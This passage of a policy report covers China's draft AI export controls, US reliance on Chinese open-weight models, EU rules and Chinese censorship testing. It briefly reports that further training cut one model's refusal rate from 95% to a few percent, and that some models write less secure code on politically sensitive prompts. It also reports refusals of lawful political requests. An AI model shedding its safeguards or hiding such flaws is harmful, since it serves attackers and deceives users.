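| Agents | High-performance agents used in those sensitive settings | Technology for planning, tool use and cooperation between agents, above set levels |
| Faked media | Certain systems for checking whether media are genuine | Highly accurate detectors, and technology for hiding data in images or video |
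| Speech and language | None | Voice recognition and translation of Chinese and minority languages, above set levels |
| Computing | None | Some chip designs, and technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

"Core data" and "important data" are Chinese legal categories for sensitive information, with core data the more sensitive. A company could need permission to export a model trained on such data, even if the data itself stayed in China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note two exceptions for important data. One covers data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The other applies when important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training material, provided that the model doesn't reproduce it and meets further conditions.

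### The three thresholds

For the largest models, the draft would control "core technology", which includes the weights, versions saved during training, source code, the design, and methods for training the model or running it faster. It would cover any model that meets at least one of three tests.

The threshold of 10^26 operations in training is the same as in the abandoned American rule, and California uses it too. No released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October 2026, according to ChinaTalk. Epoch AI estimates that the most any had used was about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold.

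A model meets this threshold if it has **at least two trillion parameters**, the adjustable numbers that include its weights. Four Chinese models had done so, including Kimi K3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Chinese developers often build models that use only a small part of their weights for each piece of text, which saves computing power. Counting operations makes these models look weaker than they are, so total size is a better measure for them. But a developer could avoid the rule by keeping a model just under two trillion parameters.

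One test in the draft export controls is whether a model ranks in the world's top ten. Officials could use rankings from leading Chinese or foreign testers or from large industry platforms, and these may measure overall performance, a specialised skill, the number of requests a model receives, safety, training efficiency or something else. The draft doesn't name a ranking, and published rankings often disagree. A fairly weak model could qualify because it is popular or unusually safe. Since the test applies at the time of export, an unchanged model could also move in or out of the controls because of a competitor's release.

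None of these tests measures danger directly. GLM-5.3, which turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, is little more than a third of the size limit. A private transfer of a similar new model would need a licence under this entry only if the model reached a top-ten list. The entry on searching for software flaws might cover the transfer, but it isn't clear when a general-purpose model counts as technology under that entry.

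### How the model reaches foreigners

Whether a model needs an export licence could depend on how foreigners get access to it. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026) write that China's Ministry of Commerce mainly considers whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A user who sends requests to a model on a Chinese company's servers doesn't receive the technology.

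| How foreigners get a model that meets a threshold | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | No technology export licence |
| In a lightweight version that runs on their own device | No technology export licence |
| From the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, with near-automatic approval possible |
| By receiving the weights privately to run themselves | Licence |
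| By downloading newly published weights | Licence, with near-automatic approval possible |
| By downloading weights that were already public | Outside the controls |

Chinese officials would scrutinize a private transfer of model weights to a foreign company more closely than publication, although publication gives the weights to far more people. If they mainly wanted to keep capable models away from foreign criminals, they would have reason to scrutinize publication more closely. Their approach makes more sense if they want foreigners to adopt Chinese models but don't want a foreign company to acquire valuable technology that its competitors can't see.

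The ministry says that eligible companies could export almost as soon as they report the transfer (ITHome, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). Even so, an automatic licence would give officials a formal step at which they could ask questions or delay a release. The ministry had not fully published the procedures that would determine how much they could use this step. According to Akin, automatic licences apply only to technologies that need a licence, while the exemption for public technology also applies to technologies under the proposed export bans. A company presumably couldn't use an automatic licence to publish a banned malware generator, but the controls would no longer cover the technology once it was public.

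### Registration has already begun

The bans and licences were proposals, but a temporary registration rule took effect on the day of the announcement. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. The rule also covers exports that were already under way. etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists the details companies must supply, including the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value.

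ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a system, and suggests that officials want better information before deciding what to license. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which could include publishing weights. Companies have to judge for themselves whether a planned release counts.

Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities reviewed the deal and had it reversed. Under the proposed rules, a similar change of ownership would need an export licence, even if the company had first moved abroad.

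Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by the end of that month. On 30 November the Ministry of Commerce issued a separate control on legged robots, which takes effect on 29 December (ITHome, *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施*, 2026).

### Trade secrets and misuse

In its public explanation, the ministry emphasises harm, saying that terrorists, criminals or other hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code against China's infrastructure, armed forces and government. It also says that controls would help keep AI under human control. The proposed ban on malicious-code technology fits this explanation well, as does the proposed ban on exporting certain techniques for modifying pathogens, which is in the biomedical part of the draft.

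The controls on large models look more like protection for trade secrets. ChinaTalk groups them under that heading with the entries on chip design and computing clusters, and puts the entries on hacking, sensitive training data and minority languages under state security. Publishing weights reveals part of a model's design, but developers usually keep their training code, data preparation and working methods private. A foreign competitor would most want to buy this private material, much of which the licence requirement covers.

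The top-ten test is further evidence of this motive. It compares models with each other instead of assessing what they can do, so ten models would qualify even if all were harmless, and the eleventh could be left out even if it were dangerous. The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced, although an outdated hacking model can still do damage. This fits the same motive, because controlling a model achieves little once foreigners have something better.

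*中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, welcomes the draft as protection for national assets. It recalls that Chinese solar companies helped create their own competitors by exporting technology and production lines. It also presents the controls as leverage against US restrictions on chips. As an opinion piece, it shows how a sympathetic observer understood the policy, but not what officials intended.

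The two motives are hard to separate completely, partly because Chinese leaders don't treat them as separate. Xi said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property was a matter of national security. The exemption for online access also fits both motives. It keeps the weights secret and lets the company earn money abroad, watch for misuse and block accounts.

The motives for the American measures are mixed too. Officials justified the June order by the danger of hacking, yet it targeted foreigners, although an American criminal could misuse Fable just as easily. The government may have wanted to keep a strategic advantage. It may also have been limited by the law, because export controls apply to foreigners and it had no licensing law for models at home. The August framework addresses danger more directly, but it also gives the government an early look at the strongest models, which would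 be useful to its own hackers and defenders.

### What the two systems leave uncovered

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Models offered online | Voluntary review before release, and one compulsory order that officials later revoked | No technology export licence for API or app access |
| Newly published weights | Outside the August framework | Near-automatic approval for models that need a licence |
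| Weights already public | Left alone | Outside the controls |
| Published rules | The White House did not plan to publish the framework | Draft published, with some procedures still missing |
| Status in November 2026 | Framework in place | Registration in force, bans and licences proposed |

Neither government plans to make publishing new weights much harder, although nobody can reverse a release. China's draft would require a licence to publish the weights of models above a threshold, which is stricter than its approach to online access, but approval could be nearly automatic. The United States is probably lenient because it wants more competition and because most open-weight models are less capable, while China is probably lenient because of the benefits that Webster describes. A future open-weight model could still become dangerously capable before officials have decided to treat it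 differently.

China's draft also does little about people who use a model inside the country, because it is an export control. CrowdStrike dates the start of Vapor Panda's campaign with DeepSeek to 17 October, one day after the announcement. Even if the final rules had been in force, they would not have stopped a group in China from using a Chinese model against foreign ministries abroad. The ministry's examples of misuse are attacks on Chinese systems, but such a campaign mostly harms other countries.

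Biological misuse is also largely missing from the AI entries. The draft would ban exports of some laboratory techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, but none of the AI entries that Akin lists depends on how much information a model can provide about those techniques. The American order in June concerned hacking, and a voluntary review of closed models does not stop a novice from downloading an open-weight model that can still provide information about virology.

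Competing states have sometimes restricted their own developers, but there is only limited evidence so far that they will accept large losses for safety. The United States issued an order that seriously hurt one company, then withdrew it within weeks. China designed its draft so that companies could keep selling access and, in most cases, keep publishing weights. A harder test will come when a Chinese company applies to publish a model that officials believe could seriously damage Chinese networks, because refusing would mean losing some of the foreign users that open release has attracted.

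## Dependence on foreign models and attempts to bar them

Many foreign users of Chinese open-weight models work for American companies. Airbnb uses them in customer support, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its main model on one. In their November report *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) called for bans on Chinese models in federal systems and in high-risk parts of critical infrastructure. How much a ban would help depends on which danger lawmakers want to reduce, but warnings about foreign models often conflate several.

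### Four worries about foreign models

A foreign model might send its users' data abroad. Its weights might contain hidden flaws or biases, or its safeguards might be too weak to stop criminals. Businesses might come to depend on a supplier that could later raise its prices or cut them off. Running downloaded weights on a company's own machines removes only some of these worries.

The worry about data applies mainly to a developer's own app or API. Someone who types a medical history into DeepSeek's app sends it to a Chinese company, and the Chinese authorities could demand it. A business can instead run downloaded weights on a machine with no internet connection, or use an American hosting company, as Airbnb does. A model allowed to send emails or open web pages could still leak data, but only if it had a flaw or an attacker hijacked it.

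Flaws hidden in a model's weights remain wherever the model runs. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a news site's account of the report, mentions independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request referred to politically sensitive topics. The flaw could be a side effect of training, and the finding doesn't show that anyone planted it, but customers get less secure code either way.

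The committees warn that ordinary tests may miss such problems. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds this vague, because any AI system may have security risks that are hard to detect. He is right that American models need the same checks. But a deliberately hidden flaw is harder to find than an accidental one, and Chinese developers answer to a government with reasons to spy on American companies.

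The food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything going into or out of a model as untrusted, including any action the model proposes. It said it allows only secure file formats, since some formats can carry a program that runs when someone opens the file. It also checks each file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the contents, to see whether anyone has altered the file since the developer published it. A hash can't reveal a flaw that the developer trained into the weights. Distrusting the output can limit the damage from such a flaw, but only where a person or another program can check the answer. One Airbnb model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, which is too many for people to reread.

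A company that runs downloaded weights can add its own filters to make up for weak safeguards, but it can't stop criminals from running the same weights without any. According to the committees, GLM-5.3, developed by Z.ai (which they call by its Chinese name, Zhipu), at first refused about 95% of harmful requests, and an estimated $4,400 of further work reduced the refusal rate to between 3% and 6%. Refusing to use DeepSeek would not have protected several of South Korea's largest banks. An attacker broke into them within days in late September and early October 2026, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

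Companies can become economically dependent on a model's developer even though it can't switch off a downloaded copy, because they will want newer models later and the developer can publish those on worse terms or not at all. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares Chinese developers' strategy to Huawei's in telecoms, with the developers giving away the weights and selling the products and services around them. A company that only downloads weights is less dependent than one that also rents Chinese cloud servers.

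| Worry | Chinese developer's app or API | American hosting company | Company's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent abroad | The developer receives the data | The host receives it, but the developer doesn't | Little risk unless the model can use outside tools |
| Hidden flaws or bias | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Weak safeguards | The developer can add filters and block accounts | The host can do so | The company has to add its own, and criminals won't |
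| Economic dependence | The developer can raise prices or end access | The current model stays available, but later ones may not | The current model stays available, but later ones may not |

### How much American companies depend on Chinese models

The committees spent seven months on their investigation and studied three companies in detail. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, including one in an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb told the committees that it could fully adapt open-weight models, while closed models offered limited flexibility. It says it still uses American models for the vast majority of its AI work.

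Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Anysphere may also have a commercial reason, since SpaceX bought it in August, develops its own Grok models and has involved Cursor in training them.

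DoorDash had authorised 25 families of Chinese models and deployed them in what it called a "non-trivial" way, meaning that it spent at least $5,000 on computing and serving each. The total could therefore be as low as $125,000. DoorDash estimated that it could switch most uses to another model almost immediately, but that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

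Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. China therefore earns little directly from their use of its models, and has no contract it could threaten to end.

The committees compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees argue that models will be harder to remove, because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. Composer 2 supports this argument. But unlike network equipment, which needs updates from its maker for years, a downloaded model can run without further contact with its developer. DoorDash's estimate also suggests that replacement is often quick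 once a company knows which model it is using.

That estimate weakens the case for publishing a domestic model before a rival does, because that case assumes users who adopt a foreign model will not switch back. Switching back might be harder for a small company with no engineers, and any company can do so only if a good enough alternative exists.

There is often no American open-weight model comparable to the Chinese ones. In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Uren notes that Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab have published models, but thinks they are not as good as the Chinese ones.

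Price matters too, because an American model can cost up to 30 times as much per token as a Chinese one when companies buy access through an API. The committees didn't estimate the cost of running an open-weight model on a company's own hardware.

OpenRouter is an American service that passes customers' requests to different models. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of the tokens in American requests made through the service. The committees point out that OpenRouter's records could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because they don't cover companies that run the weights privately.

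The records also leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which makes Chinese models look more popular than they are. People who use a service like OpenRouter are probably more willing than most to try cheap alternatives. Nobody knows which omission is larger, so the 60% figure applies only to OpenRouter's American customers, not to the whole economy.

A model's share of tokens can also differ greatly from its share of spending. If open-weight models handled 60% of tokens and closed models cost 30 times as much per token, open-weight models would receive only about 5% of the money. If closed models cost ten times as much, the figure would be about 13%. American developers could therefore lose most of the traffic on OpenRouter and still earn most of the revenue, at least while customers pay more for the best models.

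Chinese models have led worldwide usage on OpenRouter for months. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that they handled about 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, although their volume was down 6.7% from the week before. These figures have the same omissions.

### The dispute after Kimi K3

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026. Eight days later, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, to protect investment in America's leading models.

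China denied Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot had distilled Fable. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI assessed in a joint advisory that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

The complaint about distillation concerns how a developer made its model, so it doesn't show that the model is dangerous to its users. It is a better reason to penalise the developer or block its accounts than to stop Airbnb from using the model to summarise support calls. The committees don't object to all distillation. They want American open-weight developers to have "lawful access" to the leading closed models for training, which Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to resist. Some American companies also help Chinese developers legally. Forbes reported that American data-labelling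 firms earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese developers, though the committees present the figure as unconfirmed.

Microsoft (2026) hosts the industry's July letter against prohibiting open weights, which also appears as NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories argue that US leadership in AI depends on an open ecosystem that spreads AI through every part of the economy, not on a single leading model. They add that customers who hold the weights can keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single supplier, but concede that open weights carry real risks because the original developer can't control them after release.

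The letter's two main arguments concern control over data and American leadership. The first counts against barring Chinese models as well as American ones, because a company that downloads Qwen gains as much control over its data as one that downloads an American model. The second gives the government a reason to support American open-weight developers, but it doesn't settle whether Americans should be free to use Chinese models.

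More than 230 companies and organisations had signed by the time *Responsibility follows control*, a dri.es blog post by a supporter of open weights, described the dispute. Critics had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

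The two sides therefore disagree more about when open weights are dangerous enough to restrict than about whether they can be dangerous. Amodei's proposal could still lead to a ban on some foreign models. If a Moonshot model failed an American regulator's tests, the regulator could stop people in the United States from hosting or using it, but couldn't stop Moonshot from publishing it. The regulator would also have to decide what to do about foreign developers who never submitted their models.

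In August the White House retreated from general restrictions, with a review framework that did not apply to open models after their release. Congress also took a milder approach. By early September it was advancing the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

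The government is stricter about its own computers. A Department of Homeland Security order made public in October bars DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. The House committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models and to work under federal contracts, with a narrow process for exceptions. They would also stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Most private companies could still use Chinese models under these proposals.

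### Could a wider ban work?

A ban on Chinese weights would have to be enforced against people who can already download them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the US could enforce a ban on any open-weight model that fails a safety assessment, whether or not it is Chinese. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law applies to all of these companies. The article compares a ban to gun control, which can improve public safety even though some criminals still get guns.

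This is a good answer to the claim that a ban would achieve nothing, especially for models too large to run without rented hardware. But the comparison with guns is weaker for digital files, because one copy can supply any number of people. The ban would probably hinder casual misusers, as removing models from hosting sites already does, but it would have much less effect on a foreign intelligence service.

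Law-abiding businesses would mostly obey a ban on using foreign models, since their lawyers, auditors and customers would ask whether they complied. The ban would therefore work best against economic dependence and hidden flaws in business software. It would work worst against criminals who want a model with weak safeguards, so the threat of hacking is a poor argument for it.

They would also need to define what counts as a Chinese model. Composer 2 came from an American company but was built on a model from Moonshot. An American developer could also train a new model partly on a Chinese model's outputs without using its weights. The committees propose a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product. Such a list would help a company remove a flawed model quickly, even if no law required the removal. But its accuracy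 would depend on suppliers being honest, and it would become less reliable each time someone adapted a model.

A ban on downloading Chinese weights may also conflict with American free-speech law. In 1965, in *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask in writing before they could receive foreign communist propaganda by post. A ban would likewise restrict Americans' access to something foreigners had published. The comparison isn't exact, because weights are billions of numbers that people use mainly to make computers perform tasks. How far the constitution protects them is unsettled.

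The government's best precedent for a ban is probably the TikTok case. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. The justices relied mainly on the danger that China could collect data on some 170 million American users. This reasoning would support a ban on DeepSeek's app much better than a ban on weights that run entirely on an American company's servers. A rule limited to power companies or government contractors would also be easier to defend than one that barred everyone from downloading the weights.

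The cost to users would depend on what they switched to. A company that pays $100,000 a year for access to a Chinese model could pay up to $3 million for the same number of tokens from an American one, but most would instead choose a cheaper American model, accept worse results or use less AI. Brookings opposes a ban on Chinese open-weight models and compares it to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices. It also warns that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation.

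By contrast, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that businesses will always neglect security to save money at the start. DoorDash's precautions are a counterexample, though a company under congressional investigation has a reason to describe its security favorably. Montgomery's point is more convincing where other people would bear the loss. A water company that saves money on software would bear only part of the loss if a city's supply failed, so a rule for critical infrastructure is easier to justify than one for restaurant deliveries.

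Governments have several weaker tools, which differ in whom they affect.

| Tool | Who must comply | What it could reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement rule | Government agencies and their contractors | Data leaks and hidden flaws in government work | Use by other businesses |
| Rule for critical infrastructure | Operators of services such as power and water | Damage from hidden flaws where it would be worst | Models that suppliers haven't disclosed |
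| Hosting rule | Sites and cloud companies within reach of the law | Easy access to dangerous models | Existing copies and foreign hosts |
| Entity List | Anyone exporting American technology to a listed company | The company's access to that technology | Downloads of weights it has published |

Procurement rules are the simplest to enforce and raise the fewest free-speech problems, because a government can usually choose what it buys. They can still have wide effects. If contractors may not use Chinese models in federal work, a programmer at an engineering firm might have to avoid Composer 2, and the firm may find it easier to ban the model for all its projects.

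The Entity List doesn't forbid Americans from using a listed company's models. Z.ai was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3, and anyone could still download the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is one plausible chokepoint, and in November the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using American AI chips remotely. Having fewer chips may weaken a company's future models, but it doesn't affect those already released.

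None of these tools gives American companies a cheap alternative, so the committees also propose a national open-weight programme, with public computing power, shared testing facilities and federal agencies as guaranteed customers. Uren considers this their best idea, because attempts to hold back Chinese developers haven't worked as well as hoped. If a good American model were available, many companies might switch without a ban.

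### Countries with few leading developers

Most governments can't replace a Chinese model with a domestic one of similar quality, so banning Chinese models would make them more dependent on American companies. But in Europe, uncritical use of Chinese open-weight models would replace one dependency with another, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*.

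The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models regardless of the developer's nationality. Developers normally have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They also have to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models, unless they publish the model's weights under a free and open-source licence. This exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, change and share the model and the developer also publishes information about the model's design and use.

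This exemption does not cover models capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can add other models. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, even if they publish the weights. The Act's threshold is a tenth of the one in China's draft export controls, so its strictest duties could apply to a few Chinese models that fall below China's threshold.

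Some Chinese models may also lose the exemption because of their licence terms. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission took the view that a licence isn't free and open-source if it requires a separate commercial agreement for some uses or restricts users above a certain size. The new Chinese licences that require large customers to negotiate would probably fail that test. Their developers would then have to provide the full documentation, even if anyone could download the weights for free.

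The Act therefore gives a European company better information about a foreign model and some assurance that its developer has looked for serious dangers. It does little about economic dependence. European regulators also have the same difficulty as American ones if a foreign developer ignores them. They can order a model off the European market and fine its developer, but they can't delete existing copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar approach to release in general, with a tiered system in which evidence of safety determines how open a model may be.

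Singapore has dealt with dependence by using models from several countries. In December 2023 its government announced a S$70 million programme to develop language models for Southeast Asia. AI Singapore, the national programme that develops the SEA-LION models, trained the first ones from scratch. It later built versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released one built on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore can run all of these itself and adapt them to regional languages, but the versions built on foreign models depend on other developers' decisions to publish their weights.

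Many other governments also rely on developers' decisions to publish model weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are building language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 17 train from scratch, 19 start from an existing open-weight model and four do both. More than half of those 40 projects therefore use weights that someone else published, even though they are meant to increase national independence.

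Chinese open weights may become harder to get. In October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described Beijing's draft export controls as a possible shift away from its long support for open models. The controls would let officials block new releases. The June order against Anthropic showed that Washington can also cut off foreigners' access to a hosted model overnight.

If China and the United States stopped publishing new weights, Singapore could keep using its versions of Qwen and Llama, but they would fall further behind the leading models. A country whose best open-weight model is six months behind the leaders would be about 18 months behind after a year, unless it trained a better one itself. It could buy access to newer closed models, but it would again have to send its data abroad, and the supplier could cut it off.

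Such countries would also gain something if developers stopped releasing weights openly, because people use open-weight models to attack their banks and hospitals, and those attackers would get fewer new tools. A government that relies on foreign weights for its public services has reasons to want releases to continue, though its security agency may have reasons to want the most dangerous models withheld.

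## Making models conform to a government's political line

A country that builds its services on foreign weights may also import political limits that the developer's government required. China's limits are set out in unusual detail, because Chinese law tells developers what their public models may not say. They also give rise to a hopeful argument, that censorship gives an authoritarian state its own reason to invest in alignment:

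1. The state needs public models not to say forbidden things.
2. Developers find models hard to control.
3. The state must therefore slow deployment or pay for research into better control.
4. That research also makes models safer.

If this is right, China will make its models safer even if its leaders care only about staying in power. But political conformity is different from refusing to help with serious harm or staying within an operator's limits, so progress on one may not improve the others.

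### How China tests models before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises the main duties. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans them from producing content that incites subversion, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch. The CAC can fine or shut down companies that break the rules. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had completed the registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political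 Alignment*.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, lists 31 risks that an assessment should check for. They range from subversion and separatism to pornography, discrimination and copyright infringement. An assessment uses three sets of questions.

| Test | Minimum number of questions | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
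|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the model's answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

These minimums are much lower than the figures in 2024 press reports, which put the requirement at 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model had to refuse. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) repeats the press figures.

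A model must answer questions about China's political system, history and officially honoured martyrs, among other subjects, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every question about China.

Three of the 31 risks are overtly political: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and threats to unity or social stability. If a company wrote only the minimum number of questions, these risks would account for 150 of the 2,000 in the content test, so a model could fail all 150 and probably still pass. A model that missed every political question in the refusal test would fail it, because at least 60 of the 500 questions, or 12%, would concern these three risks and a model may miss only 5%.

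Under the standard, a company should also keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it weekly, employ people to monitor the service, and suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" content. It must not collect training data from any source where more than 5% of the material is of that kind. CSET, which published the English translation, was unsure whether officials could enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

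The CAC puts pressure on individual companies. After a campaign in the spring and summer of 2025, it reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that two other companies had improved their software for blocking political and pornographic content.

### What Chinese models refuse to discuss

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question up to 100 times. They tested most of the models in 2023, and DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

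Some Chinese models also gave false answers. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A false answer may mislead people more than a refusal does, because they have no sign that anything is missing.

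Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English to test whether the models differed simply because Chinese developers train on different text. The models refused less often in English, but the language made much less difference than the model's country of origin. Chinese and American models behaved much more alike on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't just less capable or more likely to refuse questions in general.

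The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the 2023 rules took effect, which may be why it refused least, though its academic origins could also explain this. Pan and Xu say their comparison can't prove that regulation caused the refusals. They wrote the questions in June 2023, so the study doesn't cover subjects that became sensitive later.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise test using 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition campaign. They wrote three versions of each request, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, and changed only the city names and the word for the government.

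The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the campaign supported the government. Earlier research had found the same pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might bring people together.

A broader comparison by the same team was inconclusive. The gap between the refusal rates of Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. But the comparison covered only eight models, and about a quarter of the ways to divide them into two groups of four gave a difference at least that large. When the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference disappeared.

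American models can apply foreign political limits too. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models the same political questions about five countries with restrictive speech laws and five with more permissive ones (Fortune, 2026). Its researchers worked from Australia, but American models sometimes behaved as though the restrictive countries' laws applied to users outside those countries.

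### Downloaded copies and general ability

Some of this conformity remains in downloaded weights. Liu and colleagues found that the difference between requests about China and those about other places appeared even among open-weight models, but they couldn't tell how much of it came from the weights rather than from software around the model. Webster writes that Chinese developers build some political discipline into the weights they publish.

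Other controls run only on the developer's servers. Ball and Hackemann cite journalists who watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had flagged it. Anyone who ran the model's weights without the filter would probably have kept the answer. People can also retrain a downloaded model to discuss forbidden subjects, much as they remove its other refusals.

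Pan and Xu warn that foreign businesses that use Chinese models could pass Chinese censorship on to their customers without realising it. Governments that adapt models such as Qwen for public services could do the same.

Nobody seems to have directly measured how much political limits reduce a model's general ability, which would require training the same model with and without them. Indirect evidence suggests that the reduction is small. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports how often models refused material from Wikipedia articles in tests between July and September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of it in English and 2.7% in Chinese, less than GPT-4.1 (3.9%) and more than GPT-5 (1.2%). The refusals listed for DeepSeek all concerned sensitive Chinese subjects.

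Side effects still occur occasionally. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Some Chinese models have also been found to write less secure code when a request mentions sensitive politics, which may be another side effect and a more serious one for businesses.

### How much obedience the Party needs

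The hopeful argument is weaker if the state can tolerate some forbidden answers, and China's pass marks suggest that it can. A model may pass even if one in ten sampled answers contains a listed risk. Censorship can also work by making information harder to find, since most people give up after a refusal even if a determined user could get the answer elsewhere.

Webster doubts that uncensored models would endanger Party rule. He points to online surveillance, the cost of hardware, and China's unusually well-developed rules for AI services hosted in the country. He argues that discontent widespread enough to overwhelm the state's powers of repression would threaten the Party with or without AI.

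These reasons are about preventing revolt more than controlling what people believe. Someone can read an honest account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre on a home computer without posting anything, so the state may never notice. Pan and Xu think censorship matters most for people who know little about politics and ask a model for basic facts. The Party therefore has good reason to want conformity in apps that millions of people use, but much less reason to worry about the few who can run an uncensored model at home.

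### Crude controls and the pace of release

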